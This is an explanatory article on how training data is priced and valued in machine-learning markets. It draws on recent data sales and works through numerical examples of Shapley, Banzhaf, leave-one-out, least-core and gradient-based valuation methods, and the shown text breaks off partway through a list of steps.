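# Data valuation in machine learning markets: how class and ownership affect what sellers' data is worth

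## What is traded when training data is sold

Data valuation is the practice of measuring how much a dataset improves a machine-learning model, which is a program that finds patterns in examples. The model's quality depends heavily on which examples it gets. A company that lacks the right examples can buy them, and both buyer and seller then need to estimate how useful a particular dataset is. Computer scientists have developed methods for this, taking much of the mathematics from economists' work on how partners should split a joint profit. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) lists AI data deals from 2020 to 2025 that run to hundreds of millions of dollars.

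On November 17, 2026, a New York bankruptcy judge approved Google's $10 million purchase of internal records from Spirit Airlines, a US carrier that shut down in May. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the records include an estimated 100 million emails and half a billion Microsoft Teams messages, and that Google intends to train AI models on them. The records are sold as a single package. *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Axios, 2026) also lists spreadsheets, financial databases, audits and presentations, but says passenger profiles and frequent-flyer data are excluded. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the data "can be helpful in improving our products and AI models". Before the judge approved the sale, Google agreed to give up employees' medical data, drug-test results and disciplinary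 records, with no change in the price.

### The parties and the goods

A seller supplies the data and a buyer pays for it. A broker may stand between them, acting as a buyer towards sellers and as a seller towards buyers (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Data Markets*). A marketplace is a platform where these parties find each other and trade. For example, the news agency Reuters now offers its archive back to 1987 on Snowflake Marketplace, an online shop for business data (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Reuters opens 39 years of news archives to AI buyers on Snowflake*).

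The start-up micro1, which also bid for the Spirit records, works as a broker. Shao (2026) reports in *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid* that it proposed to remove personal details from the records and pass them on to AI laboratories. In October 2026 it committed $1 billion over twelve months to buying and licensing data from companies, which keep ownership of what they supply. Constantin (2026), in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*, gives advertised rates of more than $100,000 for a qualified partnership, more than $500,000 for large datasets or continuing work across several teams, and more than $1 million for highly unique, proprietary data.

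*Data Pricing in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Cong, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes an arbiter who collects data from sellers, sells it, and distributes the buyers' money among the sellers. Most models assume that the arbiter takes no profit. Actual brokers may keep a share, which a formula that gives all of the buyer's money to the sellers omits. Valuation matters most when one buyer uses data from several sellers, which Cong and colleagues call a buy-side marketplace, because someone then has to decide how much each seller's data contributed.

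What the buyer receives also varies. It may be raw records, such as a hospital's X-ray images, or labels that give the answer for each record, like whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Firms often hire crowds of online workers to write labels, but Cong and colleagues point out that the labels' accuracy is hard to check because nobody has the correct answers to compare them with. A buyer may instead pay for a model that someone else has trained on the data. Cong and colleagues give the example of a Google service that classified images for $0.0015 each. Other products fall between data and a trained model. For example, micro1 turns company records into simulated workplaces where AI agents practise tasks.

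A buyer of raw data can add rows to an existing dataset, such as more patients with the same measurements, or columns, such as a new measurement on the same patients. The mathematics of valuation is much the same for both. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) proposes a market in which each seller supplies one column.

### Why data is an awkward good

Data costs almost nothing to copy, so a seller who delivers a dataset to one buyer can still deliver it to ten more. Two common ways of setting a price therefore work badly. The first is to add a markup to the cost of production. Gathering the data may have been expensive, but Zhang and colleagues note that competition tends to push the price towards the cost of one more copy, and the seller never recovers the original outlay. The second is to hold an auction, which relies on bidders competing for an item that only one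 of them can have. If every bidder can have the data, nobody needs to outbid anyone else, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the standard auction designs fail unless the seller artificially limits the number of copies.

Most licences are non-exclusive, but sellers sometimes agree by contract to limit who else can use the data. The publisher News Corp licensed its archive to OpenAI for more than $250 million over five years, in a deal that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas record as exclusive. They observe that exclusivity commands a premium. The premium partly pays for keeping the data out of competitors' models.

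The worth of a dataset also depends on what data the buyer already has. Raskar, Vepakomma and colleagues (2019), in *Data Markets to support AI for All*, describe a diagnostics company that wants to buy labelled X-rays from several hospitals. Some of the hospitals serve patients with unusual traits, so some hospitals' images are more useful to the company than others'. Suppose the company already has 50,000 images of adult chests. Another 10,000 of the same kind may change its model very little, while 1,000 images of children's chests could change it a good deal. The ranking could easily reverse for a company that starts with children's images. Raskar and colleagues call the value of new data given existing data its conditional value, and distinguish it from the absolute value of a dataset taken by itself.

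A dataset's worth also depends on the buyer's purpose. Agarwal and colleagues observe that a 10% gain in prediction accuracy is worth a very different amount to a hedge fund than to a logistics company trying to cut its inventory costs. So a dataset has no single worth that an appraiser could discover by studying the dataset alone.

A buyer cannot fully inspect data without obtaining it. Arrow described the general problem, now known as Arrow's information paradox, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer does not know what information is worth until he has it, and then he has no reason to pay. A buyer can return a car after a test drive, but someone who reads through a dataset can keep a perfect copy. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that sellers of good data therefore struggle to prove its quality, and buyers struggle to tell it from bad data. They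 add that inspection would not settle legal questions, such as whether the seller has the right to license the data.

A buyer who inspects an entire dataset may still not know how useful it is. Agarwal and colleagues stress that usefulness is hard to establish without applying the data to the task, which here means training a model on it. Several methods estimate usefulness before a sale from a sample or a summary, with mixed success.

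### Measuring a model

To value data by its effect on a model, we must first score the model. The simplest case is a classifier, a model that sorts things into categories, called classes. For example, a factory owner might want a classifier that uses sensor readings to sort machines into two classes, normal and faulty.

The owner needs two separate collections of labelled examples. The classifier learns from the training set, which is the part that sellers supply. The validation set stays out of training, and the owner uses it afterwards to check the classifier's answers. The separation is necessary because a classifier can do very well on examples it has effectively memorised and badly on anything new. (Agarwal and colleagues call the held-out examples test data. Many researchers keep a validation set and a test set apart, but for valuation the point is the same: the score comes from examples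 that the model did not learn from.)

Accuracy is the share of validation examples that the classifier labels correctly. It is the most common score, and it misleads under class imbalance, the situation in which some classes have far fewer examples than others. Suppose the validation set holds 1,000 machines, of which 900 are normal and 100 faulty, and the classifier calls every one of them normal:

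accuracy = (900 + 0) / 1,000 = 90%

The program has never found a fault, which was the only reason to build it, and it scores 90%.

The failure is visible in the recall of each class, which is the share of that class's examples that the model labels correctly. Recall is 100% for normal machines and 0% for faulty ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls, so every class counts equally, however rare it is. For this classifier it is 50%. For comparison, a second classifier catches 80 of the 100 faults but raises a false alarm on 90 of the 900 normal machines.

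| Classifier | Recall, normal | Recall, faulty | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything normal | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Catches most faults | 90% | 80% | 89% | 85% |

Accuracy puts the useless classifier slightly ahead. Balanced accuracy puts it 35 points behind.

A utility function extends this scoring from models to data by giving each possible set of training data, S, a score, usually written U(S). To compute U(S), one trains a model on S by a fixed procedure and scores it on the validation set. With three sellers there are eight possible sets: none of them, each alone, each pair, and all three. The score is usually plain accuracy, but other measures can be used. Agarwal and colleagues point out that when two classes are equally common, random guessing already gets 50%, which is worth nothing to a buyer, and they suggest rescaling so that 50% accuracy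 counts as 0 and 100% as 1. In the factory, a model that finds no faults already scores 90%, so the same rescaling would still give it a large reward.

### Value, price and payment

A value is the number that a valuation method assigns to a record, a dataset or a seller. It is measured in units of the utility function, such as points of accuracy, rather than in money. A price is the money that someone asks or pays for a dataset. A payment is what an individual seller receives, and the marketplace's payment rule is the formula that determines it.

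In Agarwal and colleagues' running example, a logistics company wants to forecast demand and offers $1,000 for each percentage point of improvement. Retail stores supply data on their foot traffic. Suppose three stores' data together improve the forecast by four points. The company would then pay up to $4,000 if its offer was honest, though it has an obvious motive to understate what it would pay. If the marketplace charges $3,000 and a valuation method credits the stores with two points, one point and one point, a proportional payment rule gives them $1,500, $750 and $750. With the same values and price, an equal split gives each store $1,000.

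In actual sales, price is more loosely tied to how useful the data is for a model. Google first offered $5 million for the Spirit Airlines records, according to Air Data News' *Google buys 600 million Spirit Airlines emails and messages for AI training*. Mercor, another AI data company, bid $7.5 million, Google went to $10 million, and micro1 then proposed $12.5 million. Google doubled its offer for much the same archive, which suggests that competition raised the offer more than any new estimate of what the emails would do for a model. Google won with its $10 million offer even though micro1 had bid more. Constantin's *Spirit Airlines data* (2026) reports that the sale agreement also requires Google to pay for removing personal details, on top of the price. Shao found no reliable market average for a failed company's data. The head of Turing, which supplies training data to AI developers,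 said that his company had paid an average in the tens of thousands of dollars for the code of failed start-ups.

The price of data can also differ from what its creator is paid. HarperCollins licensed non-fiction books for AI training at $5,000 a title and split the money equally with the authors, leaving $2,500 per title for the author. That is generous by industry standards. Of the 24 major deals Oderinwale and Kazlauskas tabulate, only seven compensate the people who made the material.

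The HarperCollins rate was also the same for every title, regardless of how much each book improved the model. Flat rates are common in bulk sales; the image library Freepik licensed about 200 million pictures at two to four cents each. For Spirit, $10 million for 600 million messages averages a little under two cents each, but that average doesn't show which messages are useful. Record-level valuation tries to measure the value of each example, which helps buyers discard mislabelled or useless records. Dataset-level valuation assigns one value to everything a seller supplies. This suits how most data is sold, because checking individual records costs too much.

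The value of a dataset can differ from the sum of the values of its records. Suppose a dataset contains the same rare fault recorded twice. Removing either copy leaves the classifier as good as before, so each record has a value of zero if value is measured by how much worse the classifier gets without that record. Removing both may leave the classifier unable to recognize the fault, so the pair can be valuable even though its record values sum to zero. Whether a valuation method avoids this problem depends on how it divides credit between records that can substitute for each other.

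## Value as contribution to a model

Sellers can duplicate each other, just as records can. Suppose a buyer wants a classifier for the factory's machines, and three sellers could supply the training data. P and Q each hold 450 records of normal machines. Their records are interchangeable for training, and having both sets is no better than having one. R holds 100 records of faulty machines. The buyer scores models on a validation set that is 90% normal machines and 10% faulty ones.

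A model trained on one class always predicts that class. A model trained on both classes has a recall of 0.98 for normal machines and 0.78 for faulty ones, so its accuracy is

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.78 = 0.96

The utility function is plain accuracy, and having no data scores 0.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| P, Q, or both | 0.90 |
| R | 0.10 |
| R with P, Q, or both | 0.96 |

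### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

A seller's marginal contribution is the change in utility from adding its data to a given set of other data. R contributes 0.10 if the buyer has nothing yet, and 0.06 if the buyer already has P's records. Most valuation methods average these contributions but differ in how much weight they give each set.

The leave-one-out value uses only one set, the data of all the other sellers together:

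leave-one-out value of i = U(everyone) − U(everyone except i)

For P this is 0.96 − 0.96 = 0, and Q gets 0 as well. R gets 0.96 − 0.90 = 0.06.

The Shapley value takes into account every subset of the training data. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns by cooperating, and two teams applied it to training data in 2019. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, named the method Data Shapley. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, were building a data market with a large US hospital. Analysts would pay to train models on patients' records, and the team needed a way to divide the money among the patients.

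A seller's Shapley value is the average change in the model's accuracy when that seller's data is added, taken over every order in which the sellers could be added one at a time. We average because the change depends on which sellers were added earlier. With three sellers, there are six possible orders.

| Order of arrival | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | 0.90 | 0 | 0.06 |
| P, R, Q | 0.90 | 0 | 0.06 |
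| Q, P, R | 0 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Q, R, P | 0 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| R, P, Q | 0.86 | 0 | 0.10 |
| R, Q, P | 0 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.443** | **0.443** | **0.073** |

By this measure P and Q are each worth six times as much as R. By leave-one-out, R is the only seller worth anything.

Leave-one-out and the Shapley value disagree because P and Q are substitutes. As with the rare fault recorded twice, leave-one-out gives each of them zero, although losing both would cut accuracy from 0.96 to 0.10. The Shapley value avoids this by giving the credit for normal machines to whichever comes first, which is P in half of the orders and Q in the other half.

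The useful number depends on the decision. A buyer who already owns Q's and R's data and is considering adding P's should use the leave-one-out value, which correctly shows that P's data would add nothing. Leave-one-out values are of little use for dividing credit for the finished model, because they add up to only 0.06 and the model scores 0.96.

The high values of P and Q can also mislead. When P arrives first, accuracy jumps from 0 to 0.90, but the resulting model just classifies every machine as normal. The buyer could have written that program without any data. Most of P's and Q's credit comes from this initial jump, and class-wise values are an attempt to address this.

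Leave-one-out values are hard to use in large datasets because almost every record has a near-substitute. Ghorbani and Zou put wrong labels into three training sets of 1,000 to 3,000 records, then inspected the records from the lowest value upwards. Ranking by leave-one-out value found the wrong labels reasonably well for a logistic regression, but for a spam filter and a small neural network it did about as well as inspecting records at random. Ranking by Shapley value took the fewest inspections in all three cases.

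A Shapley value can also be negative. Ghorbani and Zou valued patient data from 22 British health centres for predicting cancer, and the Nottingham centre's data had a clearly negative value for colon cancer. Age is the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the population as a whole, but in Nottingham's data the healthy and the diagnosed patients did not differ significantly in age. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that this explains the negative value.

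### The four axioms

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four conditions, called axioms. *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) states them for data, and each has a plain meaning for a seller.

**Efficiency.** The values add up to the utility of all the data together, minus the utility of no data if that isn't zero. In the example, 0.443 + 0.443 + 0.073 = 0.96, allowing for rounding. All of the model's performance therefore counts towards some seller's value.

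**Symmetry** means that two sellers who contribute the same amount to every set of other data get the same value. P and Q both get 0.443, even if P is a famous manufacturer and Q is a start-up.

Under the **dummy player** condition, a seller who adds nothing to any set gets zero, so useless data doesn't reduce the credit given to useful data. Q is not a dummy player because it adds 0.90 when it arrives first, even though it adds nothing once P has arrived. Likewise, a seller whose dataset copies another's still gets a positive value.

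**Linearity** means that if the buyer's score is the sum of two scores, a seller's value is the sum of its values under each. If a seller's data goes into both a fault detector and a maintenance scheduler, its value can be calculated separately for each and the results added. Linearity also allows values to be computed one validation example at a time.

Ghorbani and Zou list only three of these conditions, omitting efficiency. They argue that the three determine the Shapley value up to a constant factor and that leave-one-out violates them. This is a mistake, because leave-one-out satisfies all three. It gives interchangeable sellers the same value, it gives zero to a seller who never changes the score, and its value for the sum of two scores is the sum of its values for each. It fails only efficiency, so the axiomatic case for Shapley over leave-one-out depends on whether the values need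 to add up to the total. They do if a marketplace wants to divide a fixed amount of credit. A buyer who only wants to rank records may not care, and Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, consider efficiency unnecessary in some machine-learning applications.

### Semivalues

Dropping efficiency while keeping the other conditions opens up a larger family, the semivalues. (The formal definition adds one more condition, that a seller who never lowers the score can't get a negative value.) A semivalue is a weighted average of marginal contributions in which the weight depends only on how many others are already there. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) gives the definition in a convenient form. With n sellers, let m(s) be seller i's average marginal contribution to all sets of s other sellers. Then

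value of i = w(0)·m(0) + w(1)·m(1) + … + w(n−1)·m(n−1)

where the weights w are not negative and add up to 1. The best-known semivalues differ only in these weights:

- **Leave-one-out** puts all the weight on the largest set, so w(n−1) = 1.
- **Shapley** weights every size equally, so w(s) = 1/n.
- **Banzhaf** weights every *set* equally. There are C(n−1, s) sets of size s among the 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets of other sellers, so w(s) = C(n−1, s) / 2ⁿ⁻¹. The lawyer John Banzhaf proposed the measure in 1965 for voting power.
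- **Beta Shapley** has two adjustable parameters, α and β. Its weights are w(s) = C(n−1, s) · B(s+β, n−1−s+α) / B(α, β), where B is the beta function, a standard function in probability theory. (*Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for the weight of an individual set.) Setting both parameters to 1 gives the ordinary Shapley value, and making α larger than β shifts weight towards small sets.

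Written out for Shapley, the formula is a sum over all the sets S that do not contain i:

Shapley value of i = (1/n) · Σ [U(S with i) − U(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

In the example, P's average contribution is 0.90 to the empty set, 0.43 to sets of one (the average of 0 when the set is Q and 0.86 when it is R) and 0 to the set of two. R's averages, in the same order, are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.06. Every semivalue can be calculated from these six numbers.

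| Method | Weights for sizes 0, 1, 2 | P | Q | R | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.443 | 0.443 | 0.073 | 0.96 |
| Beta Shapley (α=2, β=1) | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.08 | 1.27 |

With these parameters, the values Beta Shapley assigns add up to more than the total accuracy. P and Q are each worth 0.90 to a buyer with no data, and Beta Shapley counts much of that twice because it gives small sets more weight.

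Changing the weights is meant to reduce the effect of noise. Training usually involves some randomness, so training the same model twice on the same data often gives slightly different scores. One record added to 10,000 others may change accuracy by less than that difference, in which case its measured contribution is mostly luck. Yongchan Kwon and James Zou designed Beta Shapley to reduce the influence of such noisy contributions, according to *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), which also describes Banzhaf values as potentially more robust to random scores. That is because Banzhaf weights every set equally. With 20 sellers, each set gets a weight of 1/524,288, whereas Shapley gives a weight of 1/20 to the contribution to the empty set, so a single unlucky score can shift a Shapley value noticeably.

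The drawback of this robustness is that Banzhaf values fall close to zero when many sellers are close substitutes. Suppose 20 sellers all hold interchangeable records of normal machines. Each contributes 0.90 to the empty set and nothing to any other set. Each seller's Shapley value is 0.90/20 = 0.045. Each seller's Banzhaf value is 0.90/524,288, or less than two millionths, so all 20 together get almost nothing. Banzhaf and Shapley nearly agree with three sellers, but with many substitutes Banzhaf behaves like leave-one-out.

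### The least core

The least core, which is not a semivalue, comes from asking whether any group of sellers would do better by leaving. If P and R together could produce a model scoring 0.96 but got only 0.50 of credit between them, they would have a reason to leave and sell their data as a pair. A division of credit is in the *core* if it gives every group S at least U(S) in total, so that no group has a reason to leave, and gives all sellers together exactly U(everyone).

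Often no such division exists. P could produce 0.90 alone, and so could Q, but there is only 0.96 to divide. The least core therefore allows every group to fall short by up to some amount e, and makes e as small as possible:

minimise e, subject to: total value of S's members ≥ U(S) − e for every group S

In the example, Q must get at least 0.90 − e, while P and R together must get at least 0.96 − e. The three payments add up to at most 0.96, so e must be at least 0.45. The same argument works with P and Q swapped, and the only solution is 0.45 for P, 0.45 for Q and 0.06 for R.

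That is close to the Shapley division, but the two can differ a lot when one seller is indispensable. Suppose a model trained on only one class is useless to the buyer, so the score is 0.96 for any data with both classes and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are now 0.64 for R and 0.16 each for P and Q, but the core gives R the entire 0.96. Q and R could produce 0.96 without P, so they must get all of it between them and P gets nothing. By the same reasoning, Q gets nothing. This is harsh on P and Q, since the model needs data on normal machines as much as data on faulty ones. The Shapley division looks fairer but is less stable, because R and Q could drop P and share its 0.16 between them.

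However, a group's threat to leave is only as strong as the offer it could get elsewhere. U(S) measures what the group's data could do for a model, but the group would still have to find a buyer for that model. P's claim to 0.90 looks weak when any buyer can turn to Q.

### What exact values cost

An exact Shapley calculation generally requires training and scoring a model for every possible set of sellers, and n sellers form 2ⁿ sets. Three sellers require eight scores, but twenty require 1,048,576, which would take about two years at a minute each. Valuing the 1,000 individual records in the example would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ scores, a number with 302 digits. The Banzhaf value and the least core have the same problem. Exact values are practical for a handful of sellers, but one usually has to estimate the values of individual records.

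The usual method is to sample. The Shapley value is an average over all orders of arrival, and one can estimate an average from a random selection. Ghorbani and Zou's version, truncated Monte Carlo, works as follows:

1. Train a model on all the data and score it. Resample the validation set repeatedly to see how much the score varies by chance, and use this variation to set a tolerance.
2. Put the records in a random order.
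3. Add them one at a time. After each addition, retrain the model, score it, and credit the change to the record just added.
4. Once the score is within the tolerance of the full-data score, stop. Every remaining record in this order gets zero.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a new order. A record's estimated value is its average credit so far. Finish when the averages stop changing much.

The truncation in step 4 saves a lot of training because each extra record tends to matter less as the training set grows. To test the method, Ghorbani and Zou computed exact values for artificial datasets of 4 to 14 records, far smaller than any that a buyer would want. The estimates had a correlation of 0.984 to 0.995 with the exact values. On larger datasets, they could only compare the estimates with each other. Stopping each order after a quarter of the records produced a ranking that correlated at about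 0.8 with the ranking from complete orders.

A loose tolerance can reduce the estimated value of rare data in particular. Suppose the tolerance in the three-seller market is 0.07. Whenever P or Q arrives first, accuracy is 0.90, which is within 0.07 of 0.96, so the procedure stops before R can get any credit. R gets credit only in the two orders in which it arrives first, and its estimated value falls from 0.073 to 0.033. The values of P and Q don't change.

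How many orders are enough? Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, give a formula for sampling without truncation. For every one of N estimates to be within ε of the true value with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

(r² / 2ε²) · ln(2N/δ)

orders, where r is the range of possible marginal contributions. Take N = 1,000, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and r = 1. The result is about 53,000 orders, or 53 million trainings. Even this is not very precise, because if 1,000 records share 0.96 of accuracy, the average record is worth only about 0.001. Reducing the error to that level would take a hundred times as many orders. The formula covers the worst case and real data usually needs fewer, but it does explain why people look for shortcuts.

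In their hospital-market paper, Jia and colleagues proposed an early shortcut called "group testing", which scores random sets of records and uses each score to estimate all the values at once. For a given overall error across all N values, the number of scores needed grows like N² log N with ordinary sampling, but only like N(log N)² with group testing. But Wang and Jia report that several later studies found no visible advantage in practice. Ordinary sampling measures marginal contributions directly, so its estimates vary less when N is small.

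### An exact shortcut for nearest-neighbour models

The Shapley value of every record can be computed exactly and quickly for one kind of model, the K-nearest-neighbour classifier. This classifier finds the K training records most similar to a new machine and gives the machine the most common label among them. It needs no training beyond storing the records. Jia and colleagues score the classifier by the share of those K neighbours that have the correct label.

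Take one validation example and number the records from 1 (the nearest) to N (the farthest). Start with the farthest and work inwards:

value of N = 1/N if its label is correct, otherwise 0

value of i = value of i+1 + [correct(i) − correct(i+1)] / K × min(K, i) / i

Here correct(i) is 1 if record i has the right label and 0 if not. Suppose K = 1 and there are three records, with labels that are right, wrong and right, from nearest to farthest. The third record gets 1/3, the second gets 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the first gets −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. The values add up to 1, as efficiency requires, because the nearest record has the right label and so the model gets this example right. A direct count also gives the third record 1/3, because it helps only if it arrives before both nearer records, which happens in a third of all orders.

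The method works because neighbouring records in the list are nearly interchangeable. Swapping record i for record i+1 changes the vote only if fewer than K nearer records are present and the two labels differ, and then it changes the score by exactly 1/K. Counting how often this happens gives the fraction min(K, i)/i. The method repeats this calculation for every validation example and averages the results, which linearity allows. Most of the computation is sorting the records by distance, which takes on the order of N log N steps per validation example. Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on up to 10 million records, and the exact algorithm was up to a thousand times faster than sampling.

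The original score divides by K even when there are fewer than K records. With K = 5, a single record with the right label therefore scores only 1/5, although the model would label the example correctly. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, instead divide by the number of neighbours present and score an empty dataset as a random guess. The corrected version is just as fast and was better at finding mislabelled records on most of the datasets they tested.

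The fast formula has two limitations for a data market. First, it values individual records, and valuing whole sellers is harder. If M sellers each supply many records, the exact calculation takes on the order of Mᴷ steps, although it is fast again when K = 1. Second, the values apply to a nearest-neighbour model, and the buyer may want a different one. When Ghorbani and Zou ranked the 22 health centres for ten cancers, the rankings from a nearest-neighbour model and from logistic regression had an average correlation of only 0.32, and for one cancer the correlation was negative. A seller could reasonably object to being valued with a model the buyer won't use.

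### Recent estimators

Newer methods are designed to get more information from each training run. Li and colleagues draw a random set, score it, and then adjust the estimates of all n values at once, moving those for members of the set in one direction and the rest in the other. Comparing each score with the average score so far reduces the random variation. To keep the overall error below ε with probability 1 − δ, their algorithm needs a number of scores proportional to (n/ε²) · log(1/δ) for all commonly used semivalues. This number grows in proportion to n, whereas the number needed for ordinary sampling grows like n² log n.

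The experiments measured how much each input column contributed to a decision tree's predictions, without retraining models on different data. This problem has the same mathematics as valuing training data, and exact answers are available for comparison. The new algorithm did consistently well, except on the Shapley value itself, for which an existing method, unbiased KernelSHAP, could be significantly more accurate. Group testing also had an excellent formula, so it would be useful to test the new algorithm on training data.

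Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Local Shapley*, did test on training data. They start from the observation that many models use only a small part of their data for any one prediction. A nearest-neighbour model uses the neighbours, and a decision tree uses the records that end up in the same part of the tree. For each validation example they sample only from the records that can matter to it. They also train just once on each distinct set and reuse the result wherever the same set comes up again. They counted the model trainings, in millions, that each method needed before its estimates settled:

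| Model | Plain sampling | Truncated Monte Carlo | Local sampling with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted nearest neighbours | 1,126 | 65.1 | 0.9 |
| Decision tree | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Support vector machine | 81.7 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| Graph neural network | 28.2 | 23.8 | 1.7 |

Local sampling needed the least computation for every model, and for weighted nearest neighbours it ran about 90 times faster than truncated Monte Carlo. But it was less accurate. Its correlation with ordinary Shapley values ranged from 0.516 to 0.839 across the four models, and was weakest for the graph neural network, where records outside the local area can still affect what the model learns. Considering more neighbours improves accuracy. With 20 neighbours per example, the correlation for weighted nearest neighbours rose to 0.901 with almost no extra computation. A correlation of 0.5 may be enough to pick out the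 best records, but it seems too low for deciding what each seller deserves. Even 1.7 million trainings is impractical for any model that takes more than a moment to train.

In *From Points to Coalitions*, Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of players instead. Their method, HCDV, groups similar records into clusters, estimates Shapley values for the clusters, and then divides each cluster's value among smaller clusters until it reaches single records. On a dataset of about 45 million advertising records, HCDV took 12.3 hours, compared with 47.5 for Monte Carlo Shapley and 15.8 for Banzhaf. Xiao, Dou and colleagues claim speed-ups of up to 100 times in the abstract, but on the four main datasets HCDV was between 3.6 and 5.4 times faster than Monte Carlo Shapley, and on one of them Banzhaf was faster than HCDV. HCDV also adds a bonus to the score for data that separates the classes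 well, so it estimates something slightly different from the ordinary Shapley value.

Xiao and colleagues also simulated a market with five sellers and 10,000 records. HCDV took 3.8 minutes and Monte Carlo Shapley took 32.5. They judged accuracy by comparing each method's values with leave-one-out values, and HCDV came closest, with a correlation of 0.94 against 0.89. This is a strange test for a Shapley method, because in the market of P, Q and R the correct Shapley values have a correlation of −1 with the leave-one-out values. The shares reported for HCDV also add up to 1.10 instead of 1. A market with five sellers hardly needs an estimate, since it has only 32 possible sets and the model, a logistic regression, is quick to train on all of them to get the exact Shapley values.

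## Cheaper estimates of value, and estimates made before a sale

Retraining a large language model on every combination of sellers' datasets is too expensive even with five sellers, and before a sale nobody holds all five datasets. Cheaper methods replace retraining with something easier to measure, and some don't require sellers to hand over their data.

### Paying per record

Paying the same amount for every record takes the least computation because it requires only a count of each seller's records. In the three-seller market, P and Q each get 45% of the payment and R gets 10%.

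R's share of the total Shapley value is 0.073/0.96, or 7.6%, which happens to be close to the 10% it gets when the buyer pays per record. But R would still get 10% per-record payment if all its labels were wrong, or if the buyer already owned P's records and needed only R's. If R could improve the model just as much with 20 records instead of 100, its share of the payment would fall to 20/920, about 2%, while its Shapley value stayed the same. Paying per record also encourages sellers to send more records of any kind. The advantage of this method is that both sides can check the result.

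### Gradient and influence scores

Gradient methods estimate each record's effect from one model. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, to reduce its error on the training records. The gradient is a list showing how quickly the error changes with each parameter. If an adjustment that suits a seller's record also reduces the error on the validation set, the record is useful:

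score of a record = g(validation set) · g(record)

Here g is the gradient, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a model has two parameters, the validation gradient is (3, −1), and a record's gradient is (2, 1). The record scores 6 − 1 = 5. With a step size of 0.01, one training step on this record reduces the validation error by about 0.05. A record with the gradient (−2, 0) scores −6, so training on it would increase the validation error.

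Influence functions refine this score by taking into account how the gradients themselves change as the parameters move:

influence of a record = g(validation set) · H⁻¹ g(record)

H, the Hessian, is the matrix of those changes. The result approximates the record's leave-one-out value, measured in error instead of accuracy. Influence functions therefore also undervalue records that have substitutes. Both methods need the labelled records, the validation set and a model, but no retraining.

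The scores apply only to the model used to calculate them. Early in the factory model's training, normal machines dominate the validation gradient, so P's and Q's records score well. Once the model classifies every machine as normal, more normal records would improve it little, and R's records score highest. A simple gradient score also gives two copies of a record the same credit, even if training on one would be enough.

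Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SecDVA*, compared several methods of this kind on image data. In-Run Data Shapley adds up gradient scores over one training run. DAVINZ predicts performance from the gradients of an untrained network, and FreeShap uses gradients to estimate Shapley values without fine-tuning. SecDVA, their own method, estimates the whole change in parameters that the seller's data would cause and compares it with the change that the buyer's test data would cause. For a given buyer, the value is proportional to

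(seller's change · buyer's change) / (buyer's change · buyer's change)

If the buyer's data would move two parameters by (3, 4) and the seller's by (2, 1), the ratio is 10/25, so the seller's data supplies 40% of the change the buyer wants. SecDVA calculates these changes with a formula that treats the network as roughly linear in its parameters. It reduces computation by comparing records only within batches of 32 and with a shared 1% sample.

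The team ran 18 tests with ViT-Tiny, a small image model. In each test, the methods scored five or six datasets for one target task. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation with the benchmark, and the time taken to value CIFAR-10 images for a CIFAR-100 task (both are standard collections of small photographs).

| Method | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
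| DAVINZ | −0.921 | 0.908 | 3,923 |
| FreeShap | −0.900 | 0.891 | 7,698 |
| In-Run Data Shapley | −0.607 | 0.902 | 1,109 |
| SecDVA | 0.825 | 0.971 | 207 |

The older methods sometimes ranked the datasets in nearly the reverse of the benchmark's order. However, the benchmark was a distance between tasks, meant to predict how well learning transfers from one to the other. SecDVA's lead therefore shows that it agrees better with another heuristic, not that it better predicts Shapley values or the accuracy of a retrained model. The correlations are also rough, since each covers only five or six datasets.

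### Diversity and relevance

A buyer may not have a validation set or may not have settled on a task. *Fundamentals of Task-Agnostic Data Valuation* (Amiri, Berdoz and Raskar, 2022) proposes comparing the seller's data with what the buyer already owns. The comparison gives a relevance score for how similar the two datasets are and a diversity score for how different they are, both from 0 to 1. The calculation uses principal components, the directions in which a dataset varies most, each at right angles to the others.

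1. Buyer and seller each put their features in a table with one row per record and d columns, B for the buyer and S for the seller. They shift every column to an average of zero and put the columns on a common scale.
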